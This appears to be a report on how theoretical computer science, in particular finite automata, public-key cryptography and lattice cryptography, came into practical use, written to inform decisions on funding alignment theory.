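# How often and how quickly theoretical computer science has become practically important, and what that implies for funding alignment theory

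## What counts as theory reaching practice

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can compute, by what methods, and with how much time and memory. It became a separate field in the two decades after 1948, when the mathematician John von Neumann called for a theory of automata. By 1970 it had its own textbooks and its own heading in *Mathematical Reviews*, according to Mahoney's *The Structures of Computation and the Mathematical Structure of Nature*. A theoretical result is a definition, theorem, proof technique or algorithm that researchers publish for what it shows about computation, before or apart from any working product.

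Everyday engineering now depends on some of those results. Others explained something engineers had already got working, and many have never been used. A funder considering a theorem with no present application therefore has to estimate how likely it is to matter, and when. The sums have been small. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing, the National Science Foundation funded most of the theoretical work the book describes, spending about $6.9 million on it in 1996, or 7 percent of the foundation's budget for computing research.

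The same question now comes up for alignment theory, foundational research that seeks definitions, theorems or guarantees about whether AI systems do what people intend. Its supporters cite theoretical computer science as a precedent. Whether the precedent helps them depends on the full record, with each case dated and the failures included.

### What the theory measures

A program that looks for duplicates in a list of n names by comparing every name with every other makes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten names and 499,500 for a thousand. Theorists drop the half and the smaller term and write O(n²), so doubling a long list roughly quadruples the work. This is called an asymptotic running time because it describes behaviour as inputs grow without limit. It ignores constant factors, so a faster machine does not change it. The National Research Council credits Juris Hartmanis and Richard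 Stearns, then at General Electric, with showing that levels of difficulty differ in how time grows with the size of the problem, not in the speed of the hardware.

A running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. In theory papers, calling an algorithm "efficient" usually means only that its running time is polynomial. A method that tries every subset of n items is not efficient in this sense, because it needs 2ⁿ steps. At n = 100, that is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. An algorithm that needs n² steps would take ten thousand steps, which the same machine would finish in ten microseconds.

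Running times also depend on the input. Finding a name in an unsorted list of n entries can require reading all of them. This is the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. The average case is for an input drawn at random. If the name is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the search reads about half the entries on average. A factor of two rarely matters, but for other problems the gap is enormous, and a worst-case theorem may then be of little use to an engineer who wants to predict running times in practice.

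If the program looking for duplicates sorts the list first, identical names end up side by side, and one pass over neighbours finds them. So any fast way of sorting gives a fast way of finding duplicates, and sorting is at least as hard as finding duplicates, apart from the time taken by that one pass. This is a reduction, a method that turns any solution of problem B (sorting) into a solution of problem A (finding duplicates). Theorists mostly use reductions to show that problems are hard, because if A is hard then B must be hard too. They have used chains of reductions to show that a great many practical problems, the NP-complete ones, either all have fast algorithms or none do.

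Finally, some theory rests on assumptions that nobody has proved. Multiplying 101 by 103 is quick, but finding the two prime factors of 10,403 takes a search. RSA, an encryption method from the 1970s, depends on the belief that this search becomes impractical when the primes are large enough. An unproved belief that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem is called a hardness assumption.

### Three dates, two lags, four roles

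Each of the cases below has three dates. The result date is the year of publication. The first-system date is the year of the first working system that people outside the research group relied on, which excludes demonstrations. The wide-use date is the year the result became a default in a major standard, product or industry. The years from result to first system are the research lag, and the years from first system to wide use are the adoption lag. The two lags tend to have different causes. Missing ideas or hardware lengthen the research lag. Habit, cost and standards committees lengthen the adoption lag, and more theory does little about those.

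Dates alone do not show whether the theory affected the practice, so each case also has a label for the theory's role. The label is "originated" if the practice began with the theory, "guided" if engineers were already at work and used the theory to choose or improve a design, "explained afterwards" if the practice worked before the theory explained it, and "unused" otherwise. A single field can have different labels for different results.

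### A model entry: finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads its input one symbol at a time, moving from state to state. *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* (Cox, 2007) describes one that accepts strings made up of an a, one or more pairs of b's, and another a. A regular expression is a compact notation for a set of strings, and the expression for this set is a(bb)+a. The machine has five states, numbered 0 to 4, and accepts a string if it ends in state 4. On abbbba, it moves from state 0 to 1 on the first a, through 2, 3, 2 and 3 on the four b's, and to 4 on the last a, so the string matches. On abbba, it is in state 2 when it reaches the last a, and the match fails because state 2 has no move for an a.

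The mathematics goes back to *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene, 1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. Kleene wanted to know which patterns of past stimulation a network of idealised neurons could respond to by firing one particular neuron. The application he had in mind was "robotology", not text search. He found that the network could respond to a class of patterns he called regular events, which can be built from simple events with a few operations. The same class turned out to describe what any finite automaton can recognise.

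Rabin and Scott published *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* in 1959. The usual abstract model of a computer, the Turing machine, may need an amount of tape that can't be bounded in advance. They thought a machine with finite memory was a better approximation to a physical computer. They also introduced the nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible moves at a given step and accepts an input if some sequence of moves leads to an accepting state. They proved that for every nondeterministic automaton there is a deterministic one that accepts the same inputs.

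The first system was Ken Thompson's version of the text editor QED, which he wrote for CTSS, MIT's time-sharing system, soon after joining Bell Labs. According to Ritchie's *An incomplete history of the QED Text Editor*, earlier editors could search only for a literal string, while Thompson's let users search for a pattern. Thompson published the method in 1968 in *Regular Expression Search Algorithm*, when the editor already used it and an assembler used a variant. The program reads the text once and keeps a list of every position in the pattern that the match could have reached. The paper's four references include Kleene and a 1964 paper by J. A. Brzozowski on manipulating regular expressions, but not Rabin and Scott.

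*A Regular Expression Matcher* (Pike and Kernighan, 2007) places Thompson's editor in the mid-1960s. The theory originated the practice, with a research lag of 15 years if the editor is dated to 1966. The Unix operating system then spread the notation through its standard tools: the editor ed in 1971, the search program grep in 1973, and egrep, the first Unix tool with the full notation, in 1979. If wide use is dated to 1979, the adoption lag is 13 years.

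That entry is right for the notation, but it is much harder to date when the algorithm came into wide use. Thompson left it out of ed and grep, which instead backtrack, trying one way of matching and, if it fails, going back to try another. Pike and Kernighan think this was good enough, because the patterns people typed seldom forced much backtracking. On one bad pattern, though, grep took about 20 seconds to search a 4-megabyte file, while an automaton took under a tenth of a second. Henry Spencer later wrote a free backtracking library, unaware that a more efficient algorithm existed, and it became the basis for the matchers in Perl, Python and other languages. When Cox tested them, Perl needed more than sixty seconds to match one awkward pattern against 29 characters, while Thompson's method needed twenty microseconds. In 2010, more than forty years after Thompson's paper, Cox announced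 RE2, an open-source matcher meant for production use, in *Regular Expression Article #3*.

Theory also misled at least one reader. McIlroy (2020), in *Regular Expressions*, recalls that a reviewer in *Computing Reviews* harshly criticized Thompson's paper for keeping track of many states at once, when everyone knew that a deterministic automaton needs only one move per character. The reviewer had missed that the deterministic machine can be exponentially larger than the expression it comes from. Al Aho had this problem with egrep, which he built on deterministic machines. McIlroy (2019), in *Happy birthday, Ken Thompson!*, describes date-matching patterns that took about 30 seconds to turn into a machine that then ran for less than a second. Aho's solution was to construct only the states the machine reaches while reading the text. Egrep counts as "guided" because people already had pattern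 search, and the equivalence that Rabin and Scott had proved offered a different way to build it, though the equivalence alone did not show how long the machine could take to construct.

### How such histories mislead

People remember the successes, but a funder also needs to know how many attempts produced them. Ten famous results could have come from twenty attempts or two thousand. *History and Contributions of Theoretical Computer Science*, by Savage, Selman and Smith, covers cryptography, networks, chip design, biology, astronomy and other fields, but names no result that came to nothing. The list includes a routing algorithm that "will be implemented" in AT&T's switches, which is a forecast. Savage, Selman and Smith infer from the recent successes that important results will keep coming. They may be right, but a list without failures can't support an estimate of how often that will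 happen.

The National Research Council was more careful, but its account still tends to leave out failures. It chose four areas (state machines, complexity, program correctness and cryptography) as representative and, it hoped, without favouring any thesis. By its own account, all four had become part of every computer scientist's basic toolkit. It also mentions a more refined theory of approximate solutions to hard problems, but doesn't discuss it in detail because computer scientists do not use approximations widely. That is reasonable in a short chapter, but leaving out theory because it isn't widely used removes failures from the history. Finite automata also have a less successful side, in the wider field of formal language theory. Surveying that field after some fifteen years of intense work, Ronald Book observed that the main interest in theoretical computer science had moved elsewhere,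 and he discussed areas where the theory "may find applications".

A second difficulty is that practitioners might have found the same ideas without the theory. Engineers designing circuits and communication systems were working with state machines in the mid-1950s, at the same time as logicians. In *Interview with Ken Thompson, 9-6-89* (1989), Thompson says that he wrote a "GREP-like program" in college, which compiled each search into a small program and ran it. It is unclear from the transcript whether it handled patterns or only fixed strings. In *Unix gre, forgotten successor to grep* (2025), Archibald describes writing to Thompson to ask whether it came before QED. While writing another editor in the early 1980s, Rob Pike extended the fast method to report which part of the text matched which part of the pattern, a problem that theorists had mostly ignored. He did not realise this was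 new. Ville Laurikari independently found the same algorithm in 1999 and supplied a theory for it, so the label for Pike's extension is "explained afterwards".

We can rarely observe practice without the theory, but Spencer's library comes close. Spencer had the notation but not the algorithm, and his library worked and was adopted everywhere, but was disastrously slow on some inputs. That suggests the algorithm helped a good deal on hard patterns and not much on easy ones. Because Spencer inherited the notation, his library isn't evidence of whether anyone would have invented it without Kleene.

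The research lag also depends on which earlier work is taken as the starting point. *Regular Languages* (Yu, 1997) traces the formal study of finite automata to the early 1940s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used them to model networks of neurons. The National Research Council begins its account of state machines with Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability. Neither starting point is wrong, but the lag for the same text editor can range from two years to thirty.

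| Starting point | Year | Years to Thompson's editor (1966) |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's machine model | 1936 | 30 |
| McCulloch and Pitts's nerve nets | 1943 | 23 |
| Kleene's regular events | 1951 | 15 |
| Rabin and Scott's nondeterministic automata | 1959 | 7 |
| Brzozowski's paper on regular expressions | 1964 | 2 |

Someone arguing for patience could cite the top of the table, and someone arguing for quick returns could cite the bottom. This report therefore measures every lag from the earliest publication of the particular definition, theorem or algorithm that the first system used. For pattern search in text, that is Kleene's memorandum, because Thompson's users typed regular expressions. The rule prevents anyone from going back to Turing to get a longer lag, but it still leaves some room for judgement. Kleene's work reached a wider public only in a 1956 book, and counting from that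 date would cut the lag to ten years.

### The choice of cases

The seven cases are public-key cryptography, lattice cryptography, zero-knowledge proofs compared with differential privacy, the PAC theory of machine learning, formal verification, type theory, and computational complexity. People most often cite these fields as precedents when they argue that theory has practical value. Choosing them deliberately biases the sample towards success, because it would be informative if even the favourite examples were slow, succeeded only partly, or only explained existing practice. To reduce the bias, each case also covers results from the same field that failed or went unused. Some bias remains because nobody cites a field that failed entirely as a precedent, so counts across many results are better evidence of the overall success rate.

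## Public-key cryptography and proofs of security by reduction

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a secret key, usually by courier. This was workable for embassies but not for a network of strangers, since every pair of users would need its own key. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, proposed giving each user two keys, a public one for encrypting messages to that user and a private one for decrypting them. Anyone could look up the public key, but working out the private key from it would take far too long. They had no practical example of such a system and called the problem "still largely open".

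Diffie and Hellman did have a way for two strangers to agree on a key while others listened. Both users, and anyone listening, know a large prime q and a base number a. One user picks a secret number x, computes aˣ, divides by q and sends the remainder. The other does the same with a secret number y. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power and divides by q again. Both get the remainder of aˣʸ, which is their key. Diffie and Hellman knew of no way for an eavesdropper to find the key without first recovering x or y, a task called the discrete logarithm problem. If q is 200 bits long, raising a number to a secret power takes at most 400 multiplications, while the best attack they knew of took about 10³⁰ operations. They had no proof that a faster attack did not exist. *Some Quotes* reports that a contemporary reviewer, J. S. Joel, was "unconvinced" by the techniques they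 proposed.

### RSA with small primes

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman supplied the missing example in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, which appeared as an MIT memo in April 1977 and in a journal in February 1978. In their small illustration, the receiver multiplies the primes 47 and 59 to get n = 2773. The receiver also needs a private exponent, 157, and a public one, 17. The two exponents work as a pair because 17 × 157 = 2669, which is one more than 46 × 58. The receiver publishes 17 and 2773 and keeps the rest secret.

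To send the letters IT, the sender replaces them with their places in the alphabet, 09 and 20, to get the number 920. The encrypted message, or ciphertext, is the remainder when 920¹⁷ is divided by 2773. Squaring four times, and keeping only the remainder each time, gives 635, 1140, 1836 and 1701. Multiplying by 920 once more gives 948. The receiver raises 948 to the power 157 in the same way and gets back 920. This always works because the two steps together raise the number to the power 17 × 157 = 2669, and a theorem of Euler and Fermat guarantees that the remainder is then the original number.

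Anyone who can factor 2773 into 47 and 59 can compute the private exponent. In practice, Rivest and colleagues recommended an n of about 200 digits, and estimated that the fastest factoring method they knew would take 3.8 billion years at a million operations a second. They wrote that no technique existed for proving a cipher secure, so the only test was to see whether anyone could break it. They also could not show that breaking RSA was as hard as factoring. Mathematicians factored a 200-digit number of this kind in 2005, using better algorithms and many computers, and by then users were moving to numbers of around 600 digits.

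### The secret version, and the slow road to the web

None of these five people knew that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, already had the main ideas. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s the armed forces found keys hard to manage, and everyone assumed a shared secret was unavoidable. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. In 1970 he proved that encryption without a shared secret was possible, using hypothetical look-up tables far too large to build. Cocks described a close variant of RSA in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). Malcolm Williamson worked out the same key exchange as Diffie and Hellman, and wrote it up in August 1976. GCHQ disclosed all this only in 1997, according to a US government profile, *Whitfield Diffie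 Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

In Britain, Ellis conceived of public-key cryptography with a telephone report and a thought experiment about tables. The National Research Council therefore goes too far in believing that it took computers, complexity theory and number theory together to make the idea "even conceivable". Cocks did need number theory, though, and an estimate of how fast the work of factoring grows as the numbers get larger.

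GCHQ's discovery also had little visible effect. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not see it as a solution to key management and never thought of digital signatures. The claim about key management is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, which begins with that problem. The claim about signatures is more convincing, as is Schneier's broader point that an army does not have the problems of businesses dealing with strangers. Whatever the reason, the openly published version is the one that spread. The National Research Council credits the National Science Foundation, which paid for part of both American projects, with letting the ideas appear in print despite pressure from the National Security Agency (NSA).

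Products took longer. In 1977 a fast computer needed a few seconds to encrypt one 200-digit block, and few businesses had a network that connected them to strangers. Lotus Notes, an office program for mail and shared documents, went on sale in 1989 and was the first widely sold product to depend on RSA. In 1995 Netscape, which made the most popular web browser, published SSL, the public-key encryption protocol that browsers indicated with a padlock symbol. Dating the result to 1976 gives a research lag of 13 years and an adoption lag of 6. The NSA's STU-III secure telephone used public-key methods from 1987, and counting it as the first system would shorten the research lag by two years and lengthen the adoption lag by two. This case is labeled "originated" because no engineer was using public-key encryption before the theory existed.

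### A proof by reduction

Diffie and Hellman hoped for provably secure systems and thought complexity theory might soon yield them, "changing this ancient art into a science". An obvious approach was to start from a problem already known to be NP-complete. Ralph Merkle and Hellman tried this in 1978 with the knapsack problem, which asks which items on a list have weights adding up to a given total. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a cipher needs nearly all of its keys to be hard to break. Adi Shamir broke the basic knapsack scheme in 1982, and Ellis later noted that schemes of this type were weak even though the underlying problem is NP-complete. Knapsack schemes therefore count as "unused".

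Michael Rabin improved on RSA in 1979 with a variant in which the sender squares the message and transmits the remainder after division by n. He proved that anyone who can undo this for random messages can also factor n. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) explains the argument with a "magic box" that takes a square and returns one of its square roots. An attacker who has such a box for n = 2773 can use it to factor n as follows.

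1. Pick a number at random, say 100, and square it. The remainder of 10,000 after division by 2773 is 1681.
2. Feed 1681 to the box. Four numbers have this square: 41, 100, 2673 and 2732. The box receives only 1681, so its answer cannot depend on which of the four was the starting point.
3. If the answer is 41, subtract it from 100. The result is 59, a factor of n. (An answer of 2732 also yields a factor.) If the answer is 100 or 2673, start again with a new number.

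Step 3 works because 100² − 41², which equals 59 × 141, is a multiple of n. Neither 59 nor 141 is itself a multiple of n, so each must be divisible by one of the primes. It is easy to see without the box that 1681 is 41², but with a 200-digit n the box would be needed to find the square root. Each attempt succeeds half the time. A fast way of decrypting Rabin's cipher therefore gives a fast way of factoring, so if there is no fast way of factoring, there is no fast way of decrypting the cipher.

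Nearly every security proof in modern cryptography has this form. The cryptographer assumes a successful attacker, builds a program that uses the attacker to solve the hard problem, and concludes that no such attacker can exist unless the hardness assumption is false. The program needs more attempts when the attacker succeeds less often. If the box works on only 1 percent of squares, the program still factors n, but it needs about 200 attempts on average instead of two.

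Goldwasser and Micali thought Rabin's theorem covered less than it seemed to. People send English sentences, which make up a tiny share of all 200-digit numbers. Suppose an attacker has a box that can decrypt only English. If he gives it the square of a random number, it will probably return nothing, because none of the four roots is likely to be English. If he gives it the square of an English message, it returns the message he already had. Neither result helps him factor, so Rabin's proof doesn't rule out an attacker who can read every real message.

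Their other objection was that an attacker may do harm without recovering the whole message. Their example was poker played over the telephone with encrypted cards. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman had designed a protocol for this, but Richard Lipton had shown that it leaked one bit of information about each hidden card, which would ruin the game if the bit revealed the card's colour.

### A definition of secrecy

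Goldwasser and Micali therefore defined what an encryption scheme should achieve. In the 1982 version, a scheme is secure if seeing the ciphertext does not help an efficient attacker guess any easily computed fact about the message. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) added the form that is now standard, in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and tries to work out which it is. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than tossing a coin.

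Plain RSA fails immediately because it always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, and anyone can encrypt with the public key. Suppose an eavesdropper sees 948 and knows that the message is either 920 or 1900. Encrypting both with the published numbers 17 and 2773 gives 948 and 2342, so the message was 920. This attack requires no factoring, so larger primes would not prevent it. Short lists of possible messages are common in practice, as with a vote, a four-digit PIN or the answer to a yes-or-no question.

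A scheme can pass the test only if it uses randomness, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The receiver publishes n and a number y that is not a square, meaning that no whole number's square leaves the remainder y when divided by n. The sender encrypts a 0 as the square of a random number, and a 1 as such a square multiplied by y. A receiver who knows the factors of n can tell squares from non-squares. For a suitably chosen y, nobody knew how to do that efficiently without the factors.

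The proof that this scheme passes is again a reduction. Suppose an attacker can distinguish message A from message B, each a thousand bits long. If we change A into B one bit at a time, there must be two neighbouring messages, differing in a single bit, that the attacker also treats differently. We can then put any number whose status is in doubt in the place of that bit and use the attacker's behaviour to tell whether the number is a square. But a difference of 10 percentage points between A and B may shrink to a hundredth of a point between neighbours, and detecting a difference that small takes about 100 million runs. The theorem still holds because the number of runs is polynomial.

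The scheme was too bulky to be practical, because it turns every bit of the message into a number as long as n, or about 660 bits if n has 200 digits. *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information* (Blum and Goldwasser, 1985) gave an efficient scheme with the same kind of secrecy, assuming only that factoring is hard. Neither scheme became a standard, but the definition is still used and has turned out to matter much more than either scheme.

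### Two ways of padding a message

Engineers dealt with RSA's lack of randomness by padding each message with random bytes before encrypting it. In PKCS #1 version 1.5, a 1993 standard from RSA Laboratories, the padded block starts with the bytes 0 and 2, continues with random bytes and another 0, and ends with the message. The random bytes stop an eavesdropper from encrypting guesses at the message and comparing the results with the ciphertext, but nobody had proved anything about the scheme's security.

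Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway wanted padding that was about as fast but came with a proof. Their method, set out in *Random Oracles are Practical* (1993), uses hash functions, which scramble an input of any length into a string that looks random. In the proof, the cryptographer treats the hash function as a truly random function, a "random oracle", which everyone, including the attacker, must query one value at a time. The reduction can then use a record of the attacker's queries. The product uses an ordinary hash function instead of the oracle. In 1994 they used this method to design OAEP (optimal asymmetric encryption padding), which hides the message with the hash of a random string, hides the random string with the hash of the hidden message, and applies RSA to the pair. An attacker who is missing any sizeable part of the pair can't unscramble the rest.

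Daniel Bleichenbacher broke the older padding in 1998 by using the error message that many web servers returned when a decrypted block did not start with 0 and 2. In RSA, multiplying a ciphertext by the encryption of any number s multiplies the hidden message by s. The attacker records someone else's ciphertext, sends the server many versions multiplied in this way, and notes which ones pass the check. Each success shows that the multiplied message lies in a narrow range, and combining the ranges eventually leaves one possible original message. After about a million messages to the server, the attacker can read the session without factoring n or learning the private key.

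Goldwasser and Micali's definition would not have ruled this out. Their attacker was a "passive line-tapper" who only listens, and they warned that any definition of security depends on what the attacker can do. Moni Naor, Moti Yung, Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon had strengthened the definition in 1990 and 1991 by letting the attacker ask for other ciphertexts to be decrypted. Rabin's cipher is insecure against such an attacker, because a receiver who returns square roots on request acts as the magic box, and the attacker can then use the method in the security proof to recover the key.

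RSA Laboratories adopted OAEP later in 1998 and recommended it for new applications. Web servers kept the old padding and hid the error instead, a patch that was easy to get wrong. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that versions of Bleichenbacher's attack still worked on more than a quarter of the hundred most visited websites.

OAEP's proof also had a problem. Bellare and Rogaway had proved security against an attacker who stops asking for decryptions once the target ciphertext arrives, but others read the theorem as covering an attacker who continues. In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Victor Shoup pointed out the gap and gave strong evidence that no argument of the usual kind could close it if RSA were replaced by an arbitrary function of the same general type. Eiichiro Fujisaki and three colleagues then proved the stronger claim for RSA itself, using a special property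 of RSA and accepting a looser reduction. So OAEP was fine, but a major standard had relied on an unproved theorem for about three years.

The two paddings are the closest thing here to a fair comparison, because they did the same job in the same decade. A practical attack broke the design of the unproved one, while the proved one survived a serious error in its proof. This is only one comparison, and Bellare and Rogaway may simply have been more careful designers, but it counts in favour of the theory.

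### Proofs before deployment

For twenty years, engineers developed the web's encryption protocol (SSL, later renamed TLS) by deploying it and repairing it after attacks. Theorists proved a central part of TLS 1.2 secure in 2012, four years after the protocol was published, a clear case of "explained afterwards". For TLS 1.3, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the standard, asked researchers to analyse drafts while it could still change them. Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee designed a provably secure key exchange that shaped the new protocol. Benjamin Dowling and colleagues published proofs for two of the drafts in 2015. Cas Cremers and colleagues used an automated prover to find that one proposed combination of features would let an attacker impersonate a user, and the designers changed the draft.

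Theory "guided" the design of the final version, which came out in August 2018. That version dropped RSA encryption, the target of Bleichenbacher's attack, and sets up keys with a descendant of the Diffie-Hellman exchange.

The security definition therefore needs its own dates, starting with a result date of 1982. The first system was probably SET, a card-payment protocol that Visa and MasterCard published in 1997, which used OAEP and did not last. If wide use means use on the ordinary web, it began in 2018, giving a research lag of 15 years and an adoption lag of 21. Counting the RSA Laboratories standard as wide use would move that date to 1998 and cut the adoption lag to one year. The later date seems fairer because most web servers kept using the old padding long after 1998. By that measure, the definition took 36 years to reach the web, compared with 19 for the encryption method.

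### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, who helped invent elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes attacked security proofs by reduction in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which they circulated in 2004. One of their objections was to the name. People outside the field take "provably secure" to mean that security is guaranteed, but the theorem only relates the difficulty of breaking a system to the difficulty of solving another problem, and neither has been proved hard.

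Koblitz and Menezes's most damaging argument concerns loose reductions. Goldwasser and Micali's proof might need 100 million runs of the attacker to solve the hard problem. If solving that problem takes 10²⁰ steps, the theorem rules out only attackers who need fewer than 10¹² steps, which an ordinary computer can perform in a few minutes. A larger key would restore the margin but slow everything down, and engineers usually chose the key size without accounting for the repeated runs. In a 2006 sequel, Koblitz and Menezes worked through the published theorem for a well-known random-number generator at a recommended size and found that it ruled out only attackers who run for less than one step.

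They also gave examples of faulty proofs, including those for OAEP and HMQV. Krawczyk presented HMQV, a key-agreement protocol, in 2005 as a provably secure improvement on the older MQV. Part of the improvement was to leave out a check on public keys that seemed unnecessary given the proof. Menezes, one of the designers of MQV, found a mistake in the proof and attacks that the check would have prevented. In that case the proof did harm, because a good cryptographer relied on it when removing a safeguard.

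A proof can also be about the wrong model. Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed in 1998 that some schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Their schemes are contrived, and nobody has broken a sensible design that way, so it is hard to know how much to worry. Omissions from the model are a more practical danger. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack on one mode of TLS 1.3 that tricks a computer sharing a key with a single partner into talking to itself. The existing proofs did not cover that possibility.

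Goldreich answered in 2006 with *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, accusing Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding decades of research. In a milder 2007 reply, Ivan Damgård conceded that theorists and practitioners both tend to misread what a security theorem means in practice, and asked them to be more careful. The best reply on loose reductions had been in print since 1996, when Bellare and Rogaway urged cryptographers to state the loss as an explicit number and designed a signature scheme, PSS, whose reduction loses almost nothing. TLS 1.3 requires PSS when a server proves its identity with an RSA key.

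Koblitz and Menezes seem right about the numbers and about the word "provable", but they are less persuasive if they mean that engineers would do as well without proofs. Web servers used the old padding without a security proof, and researchers were still finding vulnerable servers nineteen years after the attack. Much of what Koblitz and Menezes criticised could also be corrected in a way that an unproved design cannot. Shoup and Menezes could find the errors because someone had written down exactly what the scheme was supposed to achieve, and why.

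### Outside the proof

Even a tight, correct proof in a good model covers only the mathematics. Rivest and colleagues set aside theft of the private key in their original paper, saying that "the usual physical security methods should suffice". Those methods often fail. In 2014 a bug called Heartbleed, in the widely used OpenSSL library, allowed any visitor to read pieces of a server's memory, which sometimes included the private key. The programmers had forgotten to check a length, an error that no theorem about RSA could have revealed.

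Randomness is another weak point, because every proof assumes that the keys are random. In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues collected public keys from across the internet and looked for pairs with a prime in common. Euclid's algorithm quickly finds a factor that two large numbers share, even though factoring either number alone is hard. They obtained the private keys of about 0.5 percent of secure web servers, mostly devices such as routers that had generated their keys before collecting enough randomness. Implementation can also undermine OAEP, although the padding itself is sound. James Manger showed in 2001 that if a program reveals one particular kind of decryption failure, an attacker can recover a message with about a thousand queries.

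That leaves the hardness assumption. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Two days earlier, Germany's information security office was examining claims that someone had broken RSA with a 2048-bit key, the usual size, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). The details remain secret. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai, 2026).

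If someone finds a fast factoring method, Rabin's theorem and the proof for OAEP will still be correct, but the systems they cover will no longer be secure. The NSA has told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, much of which relies on lattice problems rather than factoring.

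## Lattice cryptography: preparing for a machine that did not exist

In 1994, when nobody had built even a small quantum computer, Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a large one could factor numbers and find discrete logarithms in polynomial time. Such a machine would break RSA, the Diffie-Hellman exchange and the elliptic-curve methods that later replaced them in many applications.

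Shor's method factors a number by finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, we can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length four. Halfway through it, 7² leaves 4, and 4² leaves 1, as does 1². As with the box in Rabin's proof, two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder reveal the factors, which here are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 + 1 = 5. For a 600-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can hold many powers in one combined state, and Shor found a way to make wrong pattern lengths cancel out, so that a measurement probably indicates the right one.

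A team from IBM and Stanford used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 on a quantum computer in 2001. A quantum computer that could factor a real key still does not exist, although an IBM executive thinks the first attacks could come as early as 2029, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*. Cryptographers had good reason to start preparing early, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists. They could do so because they knew quite precisely from Shor's algorithm what the machine would be good at.

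### Making random keys as hard as the worst ones

The replacement came from lattices. A lattice is the set of points one can reach from zero by adding and subtracting whole copies of some given arrows. The arrows (4, 1) and (7, 2) are fairly long, but twice the first minus the second is (1, 0), and no arrow in this lattice is shorter. Finding the shortest arrow is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method in several hundred dimensions, even for a quantum computer.

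Cryptographers first used lattices to break encryption schemes, including the knapsack schemes. Those were based on a problem that is hard in the worst case, but the keys they generated were easy to break. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai of IBM closed this gap for lattices. He described a way to draw lattices at random and proved that anyone who could find short vectors in them could also estimate the length of the shortest vector in every lattice of a related size. So if that estimate is hard to make for the hardest lattices, a randomly chosen key is hard to break too.

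The theorem is limited because its worst-case problem requires only an estimate within a polynomial factor, and theorists doubt that this looser problem is NP-complete. Its hardness is a separate assumption, with its own history of failed attacks.

Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork built an encryption scheme on the idea in 1997. A year later Phong Nguyen and Jacques Stern attacked it and concluded that a secure version would need keys too large to be practical. The scheme counts as "unused".

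Ajtai wanted to generate hard instances of a problem, not to guard against quantum computers. Some of the groundwork for post-quantum cryptography was therefore luck, because theorists had developed lattice problems for other reasons and Shor's algorithm turned out not to solve them.

### Learning with errors

In 2005, Oded Regev made it much easier to build cryptography from lattices by introducing a problem called learning with errors. An attacker tries to find a secret list of n whole numbers, s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and q − 1, from many samples. Each sample consists of random coefficients a₁ to aₙ and the remainder when a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ + e is divided by q, where e is a small random error. In a second version, which suits security proofs better, the attacker only has to tell such samples from purely random numbers.

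Suppose q is 97 and the secret is the pair 12 and 35. Four samples might look like this, with only the first and last columns public.

| Coefficients | Exact remainder | Error | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8 | 49 | +1 | 50 |
| 23, 41 | 62 | −1 | 61 |
| 60, 17 | 54 | +1 | 55 |
| 34, 72 | 18 | −1 | 17 |

School algebra recovers 12 and 35 from the first two rows when applied to the exact remainders, but gives 79 and 66 when applied to the published values. An attacker would see that 79 and 66 are wrong, because they give 42 in the third row instead of 55, but would not learn how to correct them. In this example the attacker can try all 9,409 pairs, but the smallest version of the current standard has 512 unknowns, which makes trying every combination infeasible.

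The samples can serve as a public key. To send one bit, the sender adds up a few rows chosen at random. Here the first and third rows add up to the coefficients 65 and 25 and the value 105, which leaves 8 after division by 97. To send a 0, the sender transmits the coefficients and the 8. To send a 1, the sender adds 48, about half of 97, and transmits 56 in place of 8. The receiver uses the secret to work out that 65 × 12 + 25 × 35 leaves 6, and subtracts this from the value received. The result is either 2, which is close to 0, or 50, which is close to 48, so the receiver can read the bit despite the errors.

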